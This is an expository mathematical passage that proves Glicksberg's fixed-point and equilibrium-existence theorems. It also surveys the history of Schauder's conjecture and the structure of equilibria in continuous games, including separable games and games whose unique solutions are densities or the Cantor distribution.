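The neighbourhoods V, ordered by reverse inclusion, form a directed set, so the points x_V form a net in S. Since S is compact, a subnet converges to some x in S. Along this subnet x_V − z_V → 0, because these differences eventually lie in every neighbourhood of zero, so z_V → x as well. The pairs (x_V, z_V) belong to the graph of F and converge to (x, x). Since the graph is closed, x ∈ F(x), which completes the proof.

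In a normed space we can take V to be the ball of radius 1/n, and sequences are enough. The last step does not use the convexity of F(x), because the finite-dimensional theorem already includes the averaging.

A damped version of the shift on ℓ² shows the approximation at work. Let K be the set of sequences with 0 ≤ xₖ ≤ 2^{1−k} for every k, and let

g(x) = ((1 − x₁)/2, x₁/2, x₂/2, …).

The function g maps K into itself. K is compact because it is nearly finite-dimensional: for every n, the entries of a point of K after the n-th together have norm less than 2^{1−n}. Fix n and let V be the ball of radius 2^{1−n}. We can take the centres to be a fine grid in the first n entries that includes the corners, with zeros afterwards. Then S_V is the set of all points of K whose entries after the n-th are zero, and F_V(x) is the set of points of S_V within 2^{1−n} of g(x).

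One fixed point of F_V is (1/3, 1/6, …, 2^{1−n}/3, 0, …). Applying g to it changes only entry n + 1, which goes from 0 to 2^{−n}/3. As n grows, these points converge to (1/3, 1/6, 1/12, …), which is a fixed point of g. The approximate fixed points of the undamped shift f do not converge in norm.

### A proof from Brouwer's theorem

Schauder's method for functions approximates the identity by weighted averages of finitely many points. Cobzaş adapts the method to set-valued maps. Let V be an open, convex, symmetric neighbourhood of zero, and let p(x) be the infimum of the numbers λ > 0 with x ∈ λV. Then x ∈ V exactly when p(x) < 1.

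Cover S by translates z₁ + V, …, zₙ + V with centres in S, and choose a point yᵢ in each F(zᵢ). Let wᵢ(x) be max(0, 1 − p(x − zᵢ)), divided by the sum of these expressions over all i. The sum is positive because every x lies in some translate. Then

h(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ

is a continuous function from S to the convex hull of the points yᵢ. Cobzaş obtains a fixed point x_V of h from Tychonoff's theorem. Brouwer's theorem is enough, since h maps the convex hull of the yᵢ, a finite-dimensional compact set, into itself.

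Let x be the limit of a convergent subnet of the points x_V, and let W be any open convex symmetric neighbourhood of zero. By upper hemicontinuity, F(z) lies in F(x) + W for all z close enough to x. Only centres zᵢ in x_V + V have positive weight at x_V, and these centres are eventually close to x. So x_V is a weighted average of points yᵢ in F(x) + W, and it lies in this set too because F(x) and W are convex. In the limit, x belongs to F(x) + 2W. Since F(x) is closed and W was arbitrary, x ∈ F(x).

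As in McLennan and Tourky's proof, upper hemicontinuity controls all the averaged points at once, however many there are. In Euclidean space, the argument is another way to derive Kakutani's theorem from Brouwer's. Glicksberg's proof assumes Kakutani's theorem and has a shorter last step. He thought his approximation was simpler than linear interpolation even when F is a function.

### Schauder's conjecture

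In 1930 Juliusz Schauder stated his theorem for metric vector spaces that need not be locally convex, but his proof worked only for Banach spaces. He later entered the general question as Problem 54 in the Scottish Book, a notebook of open problems that mathematicians in Lwów kept at a café. Domoradzki, Stawiska and Zarichnyi (2026) trace its history in *90+ years of the Scottish Book*. Problem 54 asks whether every continuous function from a compact convex subset of a complete metric vector space to itself has a fixed point. Schauder's conjecture is that the answer is yes. Many authors now state it for all Hausdorff topological vector spaces.

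Without local convexity, F_V can fail to have convex values even if F is a function, because F(x) + V is then just a translate of V. Schauder's averages fail too, since an average of points near x may be far from x. In L^{1/2}, the space of functions g on [0, 1] for which ∫√|g| is finite, with distance ∫√|g − h|, the only convex neighbourhood of zero is the whole space. To prove this, cut [0, 1] into n intervals over which √|g| has equal integrals, and let gᵢ equal ng on the i-th interval and 0 elsewhere. Then g is the average of the gᵢ, and each gᵢ lies at distance

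√n · (1/n) ∫√|g| = (1/√n) ∫√|g|

from zero. For large n, every gᵢ lies in any given neighbourhood of zero, and if that neighbourhood is convex it contains g. It follows that zero is the only continuous linear functional φ on the space, since the set where |φ| < 1 is a convex neighbourhood of zero.

The conjecture does hold in ℓ^{1/2}, although that space is not locally convex either. Its coordinates are continuous linear functionals that distinguish any two points, so the weak topology, the coarsest one that keeps every continuous linear functional continuous, is Hausdorff as well as locally convex. On a compact convex subset S, the weak topology agrees with the original one, because a continuous one-to-one map from a compact space to a Hausdorff space has a continuous inverse on its image. The Fan–Glicksberg theorem therefore applies to S. The same argument covers every space whose continuous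 linear functionals distinguish points, so a counterexample to the conjecture would have to lie in a space where they do not, such as L^{1/2}.

Klee introduced a condition that replaces Schauder's averages. A convex set C is admissible if, for every compact subset K of C and every neighbourhood V of zero, there is a continuous function h from K to a finite-dimensional part of C with x − h(x) ∈ V for all x in K. If C is compact, we can take K = C. For any continuous f from C to itself, h ∘ f then maps the convex hull of h(C) into itself. This hull is compact and finite-dimensional, so by Brouwer's theorem h ∘ f has a fixed point x = h(f(x)). Hence f(x) − x ∈ V, and the usual limit argument gives a fixed point of f.

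Park lists ℓ^p and L^p(0, 1) for 0 < p < 1 among the admissible spaces, so every continuous function from one of these spaces into a compact subset of itself has a fixed point. This does not settle the conjecture for a compact convex subset of L^p(0, 1), because the approximating function h may take values outside the subset. Park also gives a theorem of Adam Idzik for set-valued maps, which replaces local convexity with the condition that, for every neighbourhood V of zero, finitely many translates of convex subsets of V cover the set of image points. Every compact set in a locally convex space satisfies this condition, because finitely many translates of one convex neighbourhood inside V cover it.

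Cauty (2001) announced a proof of the full conjecture in *Solution du problème de point fixe de Schauder*, but according to Domoradzki and colleagues, mathematicians soon found that his approach did not give a correct proof. Dobrowolski had expanded the argument in *Revisiting Cauty's proof of the Schauder conjecture* (2003) and deduced that compact convex sets in metric vector spaces have a strong finite-dimensional approximation property. Kim used this property in 2004 to prove a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps in complete metric vector spaces. Because both results depend on Cauty's argument, neither has a secure foundation.

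Cauty then published a second proof, based on a theory of algebraic neighbourhood retracts. He built on it in *Une généralisation de la conjecture de point fixe de Schauder* (2012), which uses the Lefschetz number to extend the conjecture to finite unions of convex sets. Some mathematicians accept this second proof as complete, and *A proof of the asymptotic conjecture* (2021) describes it as a full solution. Domoradzki and colleagues do not think the mathematical community has accepted it.

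Others have since announced solutions. M. Ennassik and M. A. Taoudi published one in 2021, but according to *A new complete proof of the random Brouwer fixed point theorem* (2025), L. Yu pointed out in 2024 that the conjecture was still open. *A General Fixed-Point Theorem for Correspondences* (2025) derives the Fan–Glicksberg theorem from a result for set-valued maps in arbitrary Hausdorff topological vector spaces. In the abstract of a talk for August 2026, *A New Theoretical Framework for Nonlinear Analysis via the MCCF System*, George Xianzhi Yuan announced a proof that every Hausdorff topological vector space is admissible, and with it a solution of Schauder's problem. In November 2026, however, *A Generalized Lefschetz Degree with applications to Fixed Point Theory* still treated the search for admissible spaces that are not locally convex as an active subject and cited particular examples.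 If Yuan's result is correct, every Hausdorff topological vector space that is not locally convex would be an example.

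## Mixed strategies on infinite action spaces

A continuous game has finitely many players, compact action spaces and continuous payoffs. The distance game is a continuous game with no equilibrium in pure strategies. Glicksberg proved that every continuous game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which here are probability measures on the action spaces.

*Theorem (Glicksberg).* Suppose a game has finitely many players, each action space is a nonempty compact Hausdorff space, and each payoff is a continuous function on the product of the action spaces. Then the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

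The proof applies the Fan–Glicksberg theorem to the best-response map, as Nash's note applied Kakutani's. Most of the proof consists of choosing a topology that makes the set of measures compact and showing that expected payoffs are continuous in that topology.

### Measures as linear functionals

Let A be a compact Hausdorff space, and let C(A) be the space of continuous real functions on A, where the norm ‖g‖ is the maximum of |g|. A probability measure μ on A gives each g in C(A) an expected value

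μ(g) = ∫ g dμ.

The value μ(g) is linear in g and nonnegative whenever g is nonnegative, and μ(1) = 1. For example, the point mass δₐ, which represents the pure strategy a, sends g to g(a). Conversely, by the Riesz representation theorem, every positive linear functional on C(A) that sends 1 to 1 is integration against exactly one regular Borel probability measure. Every Borel probability measure on a compact metric space is regular.

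We can therefore treat mixed strategies as functionals. Peng and Peng (2026) define them this way in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* and never need to assign probabilities to sets.

Let P(A) be the set of these functionals. It is convex, because a weighted average of two positive linear functionals that send the constant function 1 to the number 1 has the same properties. If A has k points, C(A) is k-dimensional Euclidean space and P(A) is the simplex of ordinary mixed strategies. If A is infinite, P(A) is infinite-dimensional.

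### Why the norm topology fails

The space C(A)* of all continuous linear functionals on C(A) has a norm of its own: ‖λ‖ is the supremum of |λ(g)| over all g with ‖g‖ ≤ 1. Take two different actions a and b. Some continuous function g with values in [−1, 1] has g(a) = 1 and g(b) = −1, so

‖δₐ − δ_b‖ ≥ |g(a) − g(b)| = 2.

In the total variation norm, any two distinct pure strategies a and b are at distance 2, the maximum possible, however close a and b are. On [0, 1], the pure strategy 0.5 is as far from 0.5001 as it is from 1.

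If A is infinite, P(A) contains infinitely many points at norm distance 2 from one another. A sequence of distinct points among them has no convergent subsequence, so P(A) is not compact in the norm topology, and the Fan–Glicksberg theorem does not apply in that topology.

If the payoff u is bounded by c, the expected payoff is continuous in this topology, because replacing μ with μ′ changes it by at most c‖μ − μ′‖. We need a weaker topology, in which more sequences converge but expected payoffs remain continuous.

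### Weak* compactness

A net of measures μₖ converges to μ in the weak* topology if μₖ(g) → μ(g) for every g in C(A). On [0, 1], δ_{1/k} converges to δ₀, because g(1/k) → g(0) for every continuous g. The uniform distribution on the points 1/k, 2/k, …, 1 converges to the uniform distribution on [0, 1], because the expected values of g are Riemann sums that converge to its integral. In the total variation norm, the discrete and continuous uniform distributions are at distance 2 for every k.

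Under weak* convergence, the probability of a set need not converge to its probability under the limit. For example, δ_{1/k} converges weak* to δ₀, but δ_{1/k} gives the set {0} probability 0 for every k, while δ₀ gives it probability 1. The definition only requires the integrals of continuous functions to converge, and the indicator function of {0} is not continuous. This is why the theorem needs continuous payoffs.

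The weak* topology is locally convex, because every neighbourhood of zero contains a set of the form

{λ : |λ(g₁)| < ε, …, |λ(gₘ)| < ε},

which is convex. It is also Hausdorff, since two different functionals take different values at some g.

To prove that P(A) is compact, we record each μ in P(A) as the list of its values μ(g) for all g in C(A). Since −‖g‖ ≤ g ≤ ‖g‖, positivity gives |μ(g)| ≤ ‖g‖, so the list is a point in the product of the intervals [−‖g‖, ‖g‖]. This product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and convergence in it means convergence of each entry, which is weak* convergence.

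A point v of the product belongs to P(A) exactly when it satisfies

v(g + h) = v(g) + v(h), v(cg) = c v(g), v(1) = 1, and v(g) ≥ 0 whenever g ≥ 0,

for all g and h in C(A) and all numbers c. Each condition involves at most three entries and still holds in the limit. So P(A) is a closed subset of a compact space, and hence compact.

Hynd (2022), in *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games*, instead cites Alaoglu's theorem, which states that the unit ball of a dual space such as C(A)* is weak* compact. Hynd's action space is metric, so countably many functions g determine a measure, the weak* topology on P(A) comes from a metric, and sequences can replace nets.

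### Expected payoffs are continuous

Suppose two players have action spaces A and B, and let u be the payoff of one of them. If the players use mixed strategies μ and ν, the expected payoff is

E(μ, ν) = ∫∫ u(x, y) dμ(x) dν(y).

Glicksberg states without proof that E is continuous, and says that the closed graph of the best-response map is therefore "easily seen". If ν is fixed, continuity in the other measure follows directly, because integrating u(x, y) over y with respect to ν gives a continuous function of x, and under weak* convergence the integrals of all continuous functions converge. But the closed-graph argument needs continuity when both measures vary at once.

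Linearity in each measure does not guarantee joint continuity. In ℓ² with the weak topology, the inner product of x and y is linear and continuous in each of them separately. However, the standard basis vectors eₙ converge to 0, while the inner product of eₙ with itself is always 1.

The proof uses an approximation of u by sums of products.

*Lemma.* If u is continuous on A × B, then for every ε > 0 there are continuous functions a₁, …, aₘ on A and b₁, …, bₘ on B such that

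|u(x, y) − Σ aⱼ(x)bⱼ(y)| ≤ ε for all x in A and y in B.

For x and z in A, let d(x, z) be the maximum of |u(x, y) − u(z, y)| over y in B. By the maximum theorem, whose proof also works with nets, d is continuous. The sets {x : d(x, z) < ε} are therefore open, and since A is compact, finitely many of them cover it. Let z₁, …, zₘ be their centres. Define aⱼ(x) as max(0, ε − d(x, zⱼ)) divided by the sum of these expressions over all j, which is positive because the sets cover A. Define bⱼ(y) = u(zⱼ, y). Since the weights aⱼ(x) sum to one,

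u(x, y) − Σ aⱼ(x)bⱼ(y) = Σ aⱼ(x)(u(x, y) − u(zⱼ, y)).

A weight is positive only if d(x, zⱼ) < ε, so the right side is a weighted average of numbers smaller than ε in absolute value, which proves the lemma.

These are the same kind of averages that Schauder used to approximate the identity. Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame (2005), in *Nearly compact and continuous normal form games*, obtain a similar approximation from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. For a polynomial payoff, no approximation is necessary. In the distance game, for instance,

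(x − y)² = x² · 1 − 2x · y + 1 · y².

Now suppose that μₖ → μ and νₖ → ν. The expected value of Σ aⱼ(x)bⱼ(y) under μₖ and νₖ is Σ μₖ(aⱼ)νₖ(bⱼ). This is a finite sum of products of numbers, and each factor converges, so it converges to Σ μ(aⱼ)ν(bⱼ). Replacing u by the sum changes each expected payoff by at most ε. So for all k from some index on,

|E(μₖ, νₖ) − E(μ, ν)| ≤ 3ε.

Since ε was arbitrary, E is jointly continuous. By the lemma, we may also integrate over x and y in either order. The order makes no difference for sums of products, so the two iterated integrals of u differ by at most 2ε for every ε.

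With more than two players, let y be the actions of all of one player's opponents. The lemma separates the player's own action from y, and applying it again to each bⱼ separates the opponents from one another. This gives a finite sum of products with one factor for each player. Peng and Peng define the expected payoff by calculating it exactly for these sums and extending it to other continuous payoffs by uniform approximation. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), the proof uses the fact that the product measure μ × ν depends continuously on μ and ν, which also follows from the lemma.

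The payoff u must itself be jointly continuous, as in the maximum theorem, because pure strategies are included among the measures.

### Proof of the existence theorem

Let the players have action spaces A₁, …, Aₙ. The set of mixed strategy profiles, P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ), is nonempty, compact and convex. It lies in a product of Hausdorff locally convex spaces, which is also Hausdorff and locally convex. For each player i, let Bᵢ(μ₋ᵢ) be the set of measures in P(Aᵢ) that maximise the expected payoff Eᵢ against the opponents' strategies μ₋ᵢ.

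Bᵢ(μ₋ᵢ) is nonempty because Eᵢ is continuous and P(Aᵢ) is compact. It is convex because Eᵢ is linear in player i's own measure.

Since Eᵢ is jointly continuous, the limit argument in the maximum theorem, with nets in place of sequences, shows that each Bᵢ has a closed graph. The best-response map on profiles therefore has a closed graph too. The Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a profile μ in which each μᵢ belongs to Bᵢ(μ₋ᵢ), so μ is an equilibrium.

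The proof uses only that expected payoffs are continuous and that they are quasi-concave in the player's own strategy, so it also covers some payoffs that are not expected values. Hynd allows any weak* continuous costs that are convex in the player's own strategy. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, players protect themselves against departures from their opponents' expected behaviour. This makes each player's payoff concave in their own mixed strategy, and Glicksberg's argument again gives an equilibrium.

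The same proof also works for infinitely many players, because a product of infinitely many compact spaces is still compact and we can uniformly approximate a continuous function on it by functions that depend on only finitely many players' actions. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) extends Glicksberg's theorem to arbitrary sets of players by a different method, restricting a more general kind of equilibrium to the continuous functions.

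Peng and Peng determined which axioms the theorem needs when the action spaces are metric. Over a weak base theory that permits, roughly, only computable constructions, they showed that the theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of finite 0–1 sequences has an infinite branch. Brouwer's theorem is also equivalent to this lemma. The statement that every sequence of probability measures on a compact metric space has a weak* convergent subsequence requires a stronger axiom, so the existence theorem can be proved without it.

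The existence of optimal mixed strategies in one-player games is enough to prove weak König's lemma. Given an infinite tree of finite 0–1 sequences, let the player choose an infinite 0–1 sequence and lose 2⁻ᵐ for every m at which its first m digits are not in the tree. The player can make the total loss as small as desired by following a long finite branch, so an optimal mixed strategy must have expected loss zero. Peng and Peng construct an infinite branch from such a strategy.

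### Pure deviations are enough

As in finite games, we need to test only deviations to pure strategies. Fix the opponents' strategies μ₋ᵢ, and let f(a) be player i's expected payoff from the pure action a. Since f is continuous, it has a maximum M on the compact space Aᵢ. A mixed strategy σ earns σ(f). Since M − f is nonnegative, σ(M − f) ≥ 0, so σ(f) ≤ M. Therefore, if no pure action improves on μᵢ, no mixed strategy does either. Because f is continuous, testing a dense set of actions is enough, such as the rational numbers when Aᵢ = [0, 1].

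The argument also shows that a player always has a pure best response, whatever mixed strategies the opponents use. On infinite action spaces, a mixed strategy σ is optimal exactly when it gives probability one to the set of optimal actions, where f = M. The criterion for finite games, that every action played with positive probability is optimal, is not enough here, because the uniform distribution on [0, 1] gives every single action probability zero and so satisfies it trivially.

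### Ville's minimax theorem

Let u be a continuous payoff on A × B that player 2 pays to player 1. Glicksberg's existence theorem gives an equilibrium (μ*, ν*), which is a saddle point of E. As in Kakutani's minimax theorem, the maximin and minimax values therefore both equal E(μ*, ν*):

max over μ of min over ν of E(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of E(μ, ν).

In 1938, Ville published an algebraic proof for finite games and also proved this equation for players who each choose a number in [0, 1]. Borel had asked him to write up a course of lectures on games of chance and had pointed out von Neumann's paper. In *Game theory, duality, economic growth* (Ville, 2009), a translation of a 1983 article, Ville recalls that von Neumann's proof could not be used in an elementary course, so he looked for a simpler one, starting with a drawing of a gabled roof.

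In the drawing for matching pennies, the floor is the interval of player 1's probabilities p of playing heads, and height is player 1's expected payoff. The payoff is 2p − 1 if player 2 plays heads and 1 − 2p if player 2 plays tails, which gives two lines. For each p, player 1 can guarantee only the lower of the two, −|2p − 1|, which forms the roof. The roof peaks at p = 1/2, and its height there, 0, is the maximin value. The average of the two lines is the horizontal line through the peak, so if player 2 plays heads and tails with equal probability, player 1 gets 0 whatever p is. The minimax value is therefore also 0. With more actions, the roof becomes a convex pyramid in a higher dimension.

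The general argument needs only a theorem about convex sets, not a fixed-point theorem. According to Ville's 1955 *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (Ville, 2009), the simplicity of this approach made the extension to continuous sets of strategies possible. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* describes Ville's proof for the unit square, which compares the game with its versions on finite grids. Von Neumann wrote in 1953 that Ville discovered the connection with convex sets ten years after von Neumann's own proof.

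### The solution of the distance game

In the distance game, player 2 pays player 1 (x − y)². Let m and s be the mean and variance of player 1's mixed strategy μ, and let n and t be the mean and variance of player 2's mixed strategy ν. Expanding the square gives

E(μ, ν) = s + t + (m − n)².

Player 2 wants to minimise this and controls only n and t. The unique best response is t = 0 and n = m, which is the pure strategy y = m, so player 2 never randomises in equilibrium.

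If y ≠ 1/2, player 1's only best response is the endpoint farther from y, so player 1's mean would not equal y. At y = 1/2, both endpoints are optimal, and player 1 must play each with probability 1/2 for the mean to be 1/2. This is the only equilibrium, and its value is 1/4.

We can check player 1's guarantee directly. If player 1 puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint, player 2's choice of y costs

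½y² + ½(1 − y)² = 1/4 + (y − 1/2)²,

which is at least 1/4, whereas in pure strategies player 1 could guarantee only 0. Player 2 can still hold player 1 to 1/4 by choosing 1/2. Mixing uniformly over [0, 1] would guarantee the variance of the uniform distribution, which is 1/12. No mixed strategy on [0, 1] has a variance above 1/4.

The calculation reduces the infinite-dimensional best-response map to the threshold map with its jump moved to 1/2. If player 1 plays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, player 2's best response is y = p, and the threshold map sends each y to the set of player 1's optimal values of p. Mixing enlarges the image of 1/2 from {0, 1} to [0, 1], which makes 1/2 a fixed point.

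Glicksberg points out that equilibria also exist if a player is restricted to a weak* closed convex set of mixed strategies. Suppose that player 1's average action may not exceed 1/4. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4, player 2 plays 1/4, and player 1 earns 3/16. Checking pure deviations is no longer enough to verify an equilibrium, because a permitted mixture can earn more than every permitted pure strategy. Against y = 1/4, player 1's best permitted pure strategy is 0, which earns only 1/16.

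### Three results with one name

Authors use the name "Glicksberg's theorem" for three different results.

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point theorem (1952) | Compact convex set in a locally convex space; set-valued map with a closed graph and nonempty convex values | Some point belongs to its own image |
| Existence theorem (1952) | Finitely many players, compact action spaces, continuous payoffs | There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies |
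| Minimax theorem (1950) | Two-player zero-sum game on compact metric spaces with a semicontinuous payoff | The best guarantees of the two players coincide |

*No fixed-point guarantee of Nash equilibrium in quantum games* (2016) uses the name "Glicksberg's theorem" for the fixed-point theorem. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) uses it for the theorem that mixed equilibria exist, which it proves by finite approximations instead of a fixed-point theorem for measures. The fixed-point theorem implies the existence theorem, which implies the minimax theorem for continuous payoffs.

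The minimax theorem for semicontinuous payoffs, which may jump in one direction only, comes from a separate memorandum that Glicksberg wrote for the RAND Corporation, *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs*. The 1952 paper, which some accounts cite for this result, treats only continuous payoffs. The existence theorem and the minimax theorem do not imply each other, because the first requires continuous payoffs and the second covers only two-player zero-sum games.

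### Metric action spaces are enough

Glicksberg's theorem allows action spaces that are not metrizable, such as the space of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with pointwise convergence. Harris and colleagues called this extra generality "illusory" because they proved that every continuous game has compact metric action spaces once we merge each player's actions whenever switching between them never changes anyone's payoff.

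For two actions a and a′ of player i, let dᵢ(a, a′) be the largest change in any player's payoff that switching from a to a′ can cause, over all actions of the opponents. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used this distance in 1983. If dᵢ(a, a′) = 0, the actions are strategically equivalent and we merge them. After merging, dᵢ is a metric.

By the maximum theorem, dᵢ is continuous on the original action space, so the map that sends each action to its merged class is continuous. The merged space is the image of a compact space under this map, so it is compact. Payoffs are also continuous in the new metric. Changing only player i's action changes any payoff by at most the dᵢ-distance between the old and new actions, so changing all the players' actions one at a time changes it by at most the sum of these distances. Merging preserves expected payoffs, so a profile is an equilibrium of the original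 game exactly when the corresponding profile is an equilibrium of the merged game.

Suppose player 1 chooses a function h from [0, 1] to [0, 1], player 2 chooses a number y, and player 2 pays (h(1/2) − y)². All functions with the same value at 1/2 are equivalent, and merging them gives the distance game. In general, a continuous payoff depends on the values of h at no more than countably many points.

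Harris and colleagues also use dᵢ to recognise when a game with bounded payoffs, given without any topology, is part of a continuous game. The condition is that for every ε > 0, each player has a finite set of actions such that every other action of that player is within ε of one of them in dᵢ. Adding the missing limit points then gives a continuous game that contains the original game as a dense part.

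In one of their examples, each of two players chooses a number sᵢ in [0, 1] and receives sᵢ + sᵢsⱼ if sᵢ < 1 and −1 if sᵢ = 1, where sⱼ is the other player's choice. No equilibrium exists, because each player wants to move closer to 1 without reaching it. For actions below 1, the distance dᵢ is at most twice the ordinary distance, so the condition holds. In the enlarged game, each player has one extra action, distinct from 1, that represents the limit as sᵢ approaches 1 from below. In the only equilibrium of this game, both players choose the extra action and each receives 2.

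The condition fails if each of two players chooses a number in (0, 1] and receives 1 for choosing the strictly lower number and 0 otherwise. Any two different actions are at distance 1, because the opponent can choose a number that only the lower of the two beats, so no finite set of actions comes close to all the others. The game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, because the players' expected payoffs sum to at most 1. One of them therefore gets at most 1/2, but could get arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing a small enough number.

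## What the equilibria of continuous games look like

Glicksberg's existence theorem does not restrict the form of equilibrium measures. In the distance game, one player mixes between two actions and the other plays a single action. In other continuous games, the only equilibrium spreads each player's probability over a whole interval or over the Cantor set.

### Payoffs that are sums of products

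A continuous game is separable if every payoff is a finite sum of products of continuous functions, each depending on one player's action. Each player i then has continuous functions f₁, …, fₘ on the action space Aᵢ such that every player's payoff is a linear combination of f₁(aᵢ), …, fₘ(aᵢ) with coefficients that depend only on the other players' actions. Finite games are separable, and so are polynomial games, in which players choose numbers from intervals and the payoffs are polynomials. Melvin Dresher, Samuel Karlin and Lloyd Shapley introduced separable zero-sum games around 1950. In *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (2007), Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo extended the theory to any number of players and to payoffs that need not sum to zero.

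If player i uses the mixed strategy μ, all expected payoffs depend on μ only through the m numbers μ(f₁), …, μ(fₘ). In a polynomial game these are the moments of μ, such as its mean and its mean square. Let f(a) be the point (f₁(a), …, fₘ(a)), and let K be the convex hull of the points f(a) for a in Aᵢ. K is compact because Aᵢ is compact and f is continuous.

The moments of any mixed strategy μ form a point of K. Otherwise, some linear function would be larger at that point than anywhere on K, which is impossible because its value there is an average of its values at the points f(a), all of which lie in K. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of K is a weighted average of at most m + 1 of the points f(a), so some mixed strategy τ over at most m + 1 actions has the same moments as μ.

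An equilibrium exists by Glicksberg's theorem. Replacing player i's strategy in it with τ changes nobody's expected payoff, whatever the other players do, so the new profile is also an equilibrium. Doing the same for each player in turn gives an equilibrium in which every player uses finitely many actions.

Stein and colleagues lower the bound by choosing τ from the actions that player i already uses. These are all optimal, so τ is optimal too, and it only has to preserve the other players' payoffs. They define player i's rank ρᵢ as the dimension of the set of mixed strategies after we identify any two that always give the other players the same payoffs. Then ρᵢ + 1 actions are enough. For example, let x and y lie in [−1, 1], with payoffs

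u₁ = 2xy + 3y³ − 2x³ − x − 3x²y²,
u₂ = 2x²y² − 4y³ − x² + 4y + x²y.

Counting the powers from 0 to 3 bounds the number of actions each player needs at five. But u₂ depends on x only through x², so player 1 needs at most two actions, and u₁ depends on y through y, y² and y³, so player 2 needs at most four. In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays x = −1 with probability about 0.55 and x ≈ 0.115 otherwise, and player 2 plays y ≈ 0.717. Player 1 needs both actions because, if player 1 always played the same x, player 2's best response would make player 1 prefer a different x.

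Stein and colleagues also prove that a continuous game has finite rank only if it is separable, so the argument applies only to separable games. A game of infinite rank can still have a simple equilibrium. Suppose each of two players chooses a sequence of numbers in [0, 1] and both receive Σ 2⁻ᵏxₖyₖ. This game is not separable, but every mixed strategy gives the same payoffs as the sequence of its means, and both players choosing 1, 1, 1, … is an equilibrium.

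### Equilibria that need infinitely many actions

Let two players choose x and y in [0, 1], and let player 2 pay player 1

H(x, y) = (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 − xy)/(1 + xy)².

Suppose player 1 draws x from the probability density 2/(π√x(1 + x)). If we substitute x = t², player 1's expected payoff against y becomes

(4/π)(1 + y) ∫₀¹ (1 − yt²)/(1 + yt²)² dt.

The integrand is the derivative of t/(1 + yt²), so the integral is 1/(1 + y) and the payoff is 4/π for every y. Since H is symmetric in x and y, player 2 can hold player 1 to 4/π with the same density. The two densities therefore form an equilibrium, which is unique. The value 4/π is irrational, but *A Class of Games with Unique Density Function Solutions* (Glicksberg and Gross, 1950) gives a game with a rational payoff and a rational value whose unique solution is still a pair of densities.

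We can also start from the distributions and construct a game around them. Let f and g be any two probability distributions on [0, 1] with infinite support, where the support is the smallest closed set of probability one. Let aₙ and bₙ be their n-th moments, and let player 2 pay player 1

H(x, y) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ(xⁿ − aₙ)(yⁿ − bₙ),

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3, …. The series converges uniformly, so H is continuous. If player 1 uses f, the average of each factor xⁿ − aₙ is zero, so the payoff is zero for every y. Likewise g holds player 1 to zero, so (f, g) is an equilibrium.

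To show that f is player 1's only optimal strategy, suppose that μ is also optimal and let cₙ be its n-th moment minus aₙ. The expected payoff against y is

Σ 2⁻ⁿcₙ(yⁿ − bₙ),

which is nonnegative for every y because μ guarantees the value 0. Its average under g is zero, so it vanishes on the support of g. This expression is a power series in y that converges for |y| < 2, and such a series can vanish at infinitely many points of [0, 1] only if all its coefficients are zero. So every cₙ is zero, and μ has the same moments as f. Since polynomials approximate every continuous function on [0, 1], the moments determine the distribution, and μ = f. The same argument shows that g is unique.

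The argument requires only that the opponent have an optimal strategy with infinite support. In *A Class of Games with Unique Solutions*, Glicksberg and Gross (1951) generalize this observation to a class of games on the square: if one player has an optimal strategy whose distribution function is not a step function, the other player's optimal strategy is unique.

Glicksberg and Gross (1951), in *Continuous Games with Given Unique Solutions*, proved that every pair of distributions on the interval, with finite or infinite support, is the unique solution of some continuous zero-sum game. Rehbeck (2018), in *Note on unique Nash equilibrium in continuous games*, showed that when the strategy spaces are infinite metric spaces, any profile of finitely supported mixed strategies is the unique equilibrium of some separable game. If the spaces also lie in Euclidean space and have infinitely many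 cluster points, the game can be chosen to be polynomial. Rehbeck's result cannot extend to infinite supports, because every separable game has an equilibrium with finite supports. By the rank bound, a player who mixes k actions in a unique equilibrium must have rank at least k − 1.

In a zero-sum game with a continuous payoff, each player's optimal strategies form a nonempty, convex, weak* closed set. Conversely, Glicksberg and Gross (1952) proved in *Optimal Sets for Games Over the Square* that every such set of distributions on [0, 1] is the full set of one player's optimal strategies in some game with a continuous payoff.

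### Gross's game and the Cantor distribution

Each base-3 digit of a number drawn from the Cantor distribution is 0 or 2, chosen by a separate fair coin toss. The number always lies in the Cantor set, which has length zero, so the distribution has no density. It also has no point masses, meaning that no single number has positive probability.

Our construction above gives a continuous game in which this is the only optimal strategy, but the payoff involves all the moments of the Cantor distribution. Oliver Gross found a much simpler payoff, which *A Rational Game on the Square* describes as a continuous rational function with rational coefficients. We can build such a payoff from the self-similarity of the Cantor distribution.

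If X has this distribution, its first digit is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the remaining digits form another Cantor-distributed number, divided by 3. The distribution is also symmetric about 1/2. So X has the same distribution as a fair mixture of X/3 and 1 − X/3. No other distribution on [0, 1] has this property, because applying it k times fixes the probabilities of all the intervals of length 3⁻ᵏ that remain at the k-th stage of constructing the Cantor set. Let

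φₙ(x) = 2xⁿ − (x/3)ⁿ − (1 − x/3)ⁿ.

Since moments determine a distribution, the Cantor distribution is the only one under which every φₙ has average zero. Now let player 2 pay player 1

H(x, y) = Σ 2⁻ⁿφₙ(x)φₙ(y),

with the sum over n = 0, 1, 2, …. Multiplying out gives nine geometric series of the form Σ (ab/2)ⁿ = 2/(2 − ab), with coefficients, where a is one of x, x/3 and 1 − x/3, and b is the corresponding expression in y. Since ab ≤ 1, the denominators never vanish, and H is a continuous rational function with rational coefficients.

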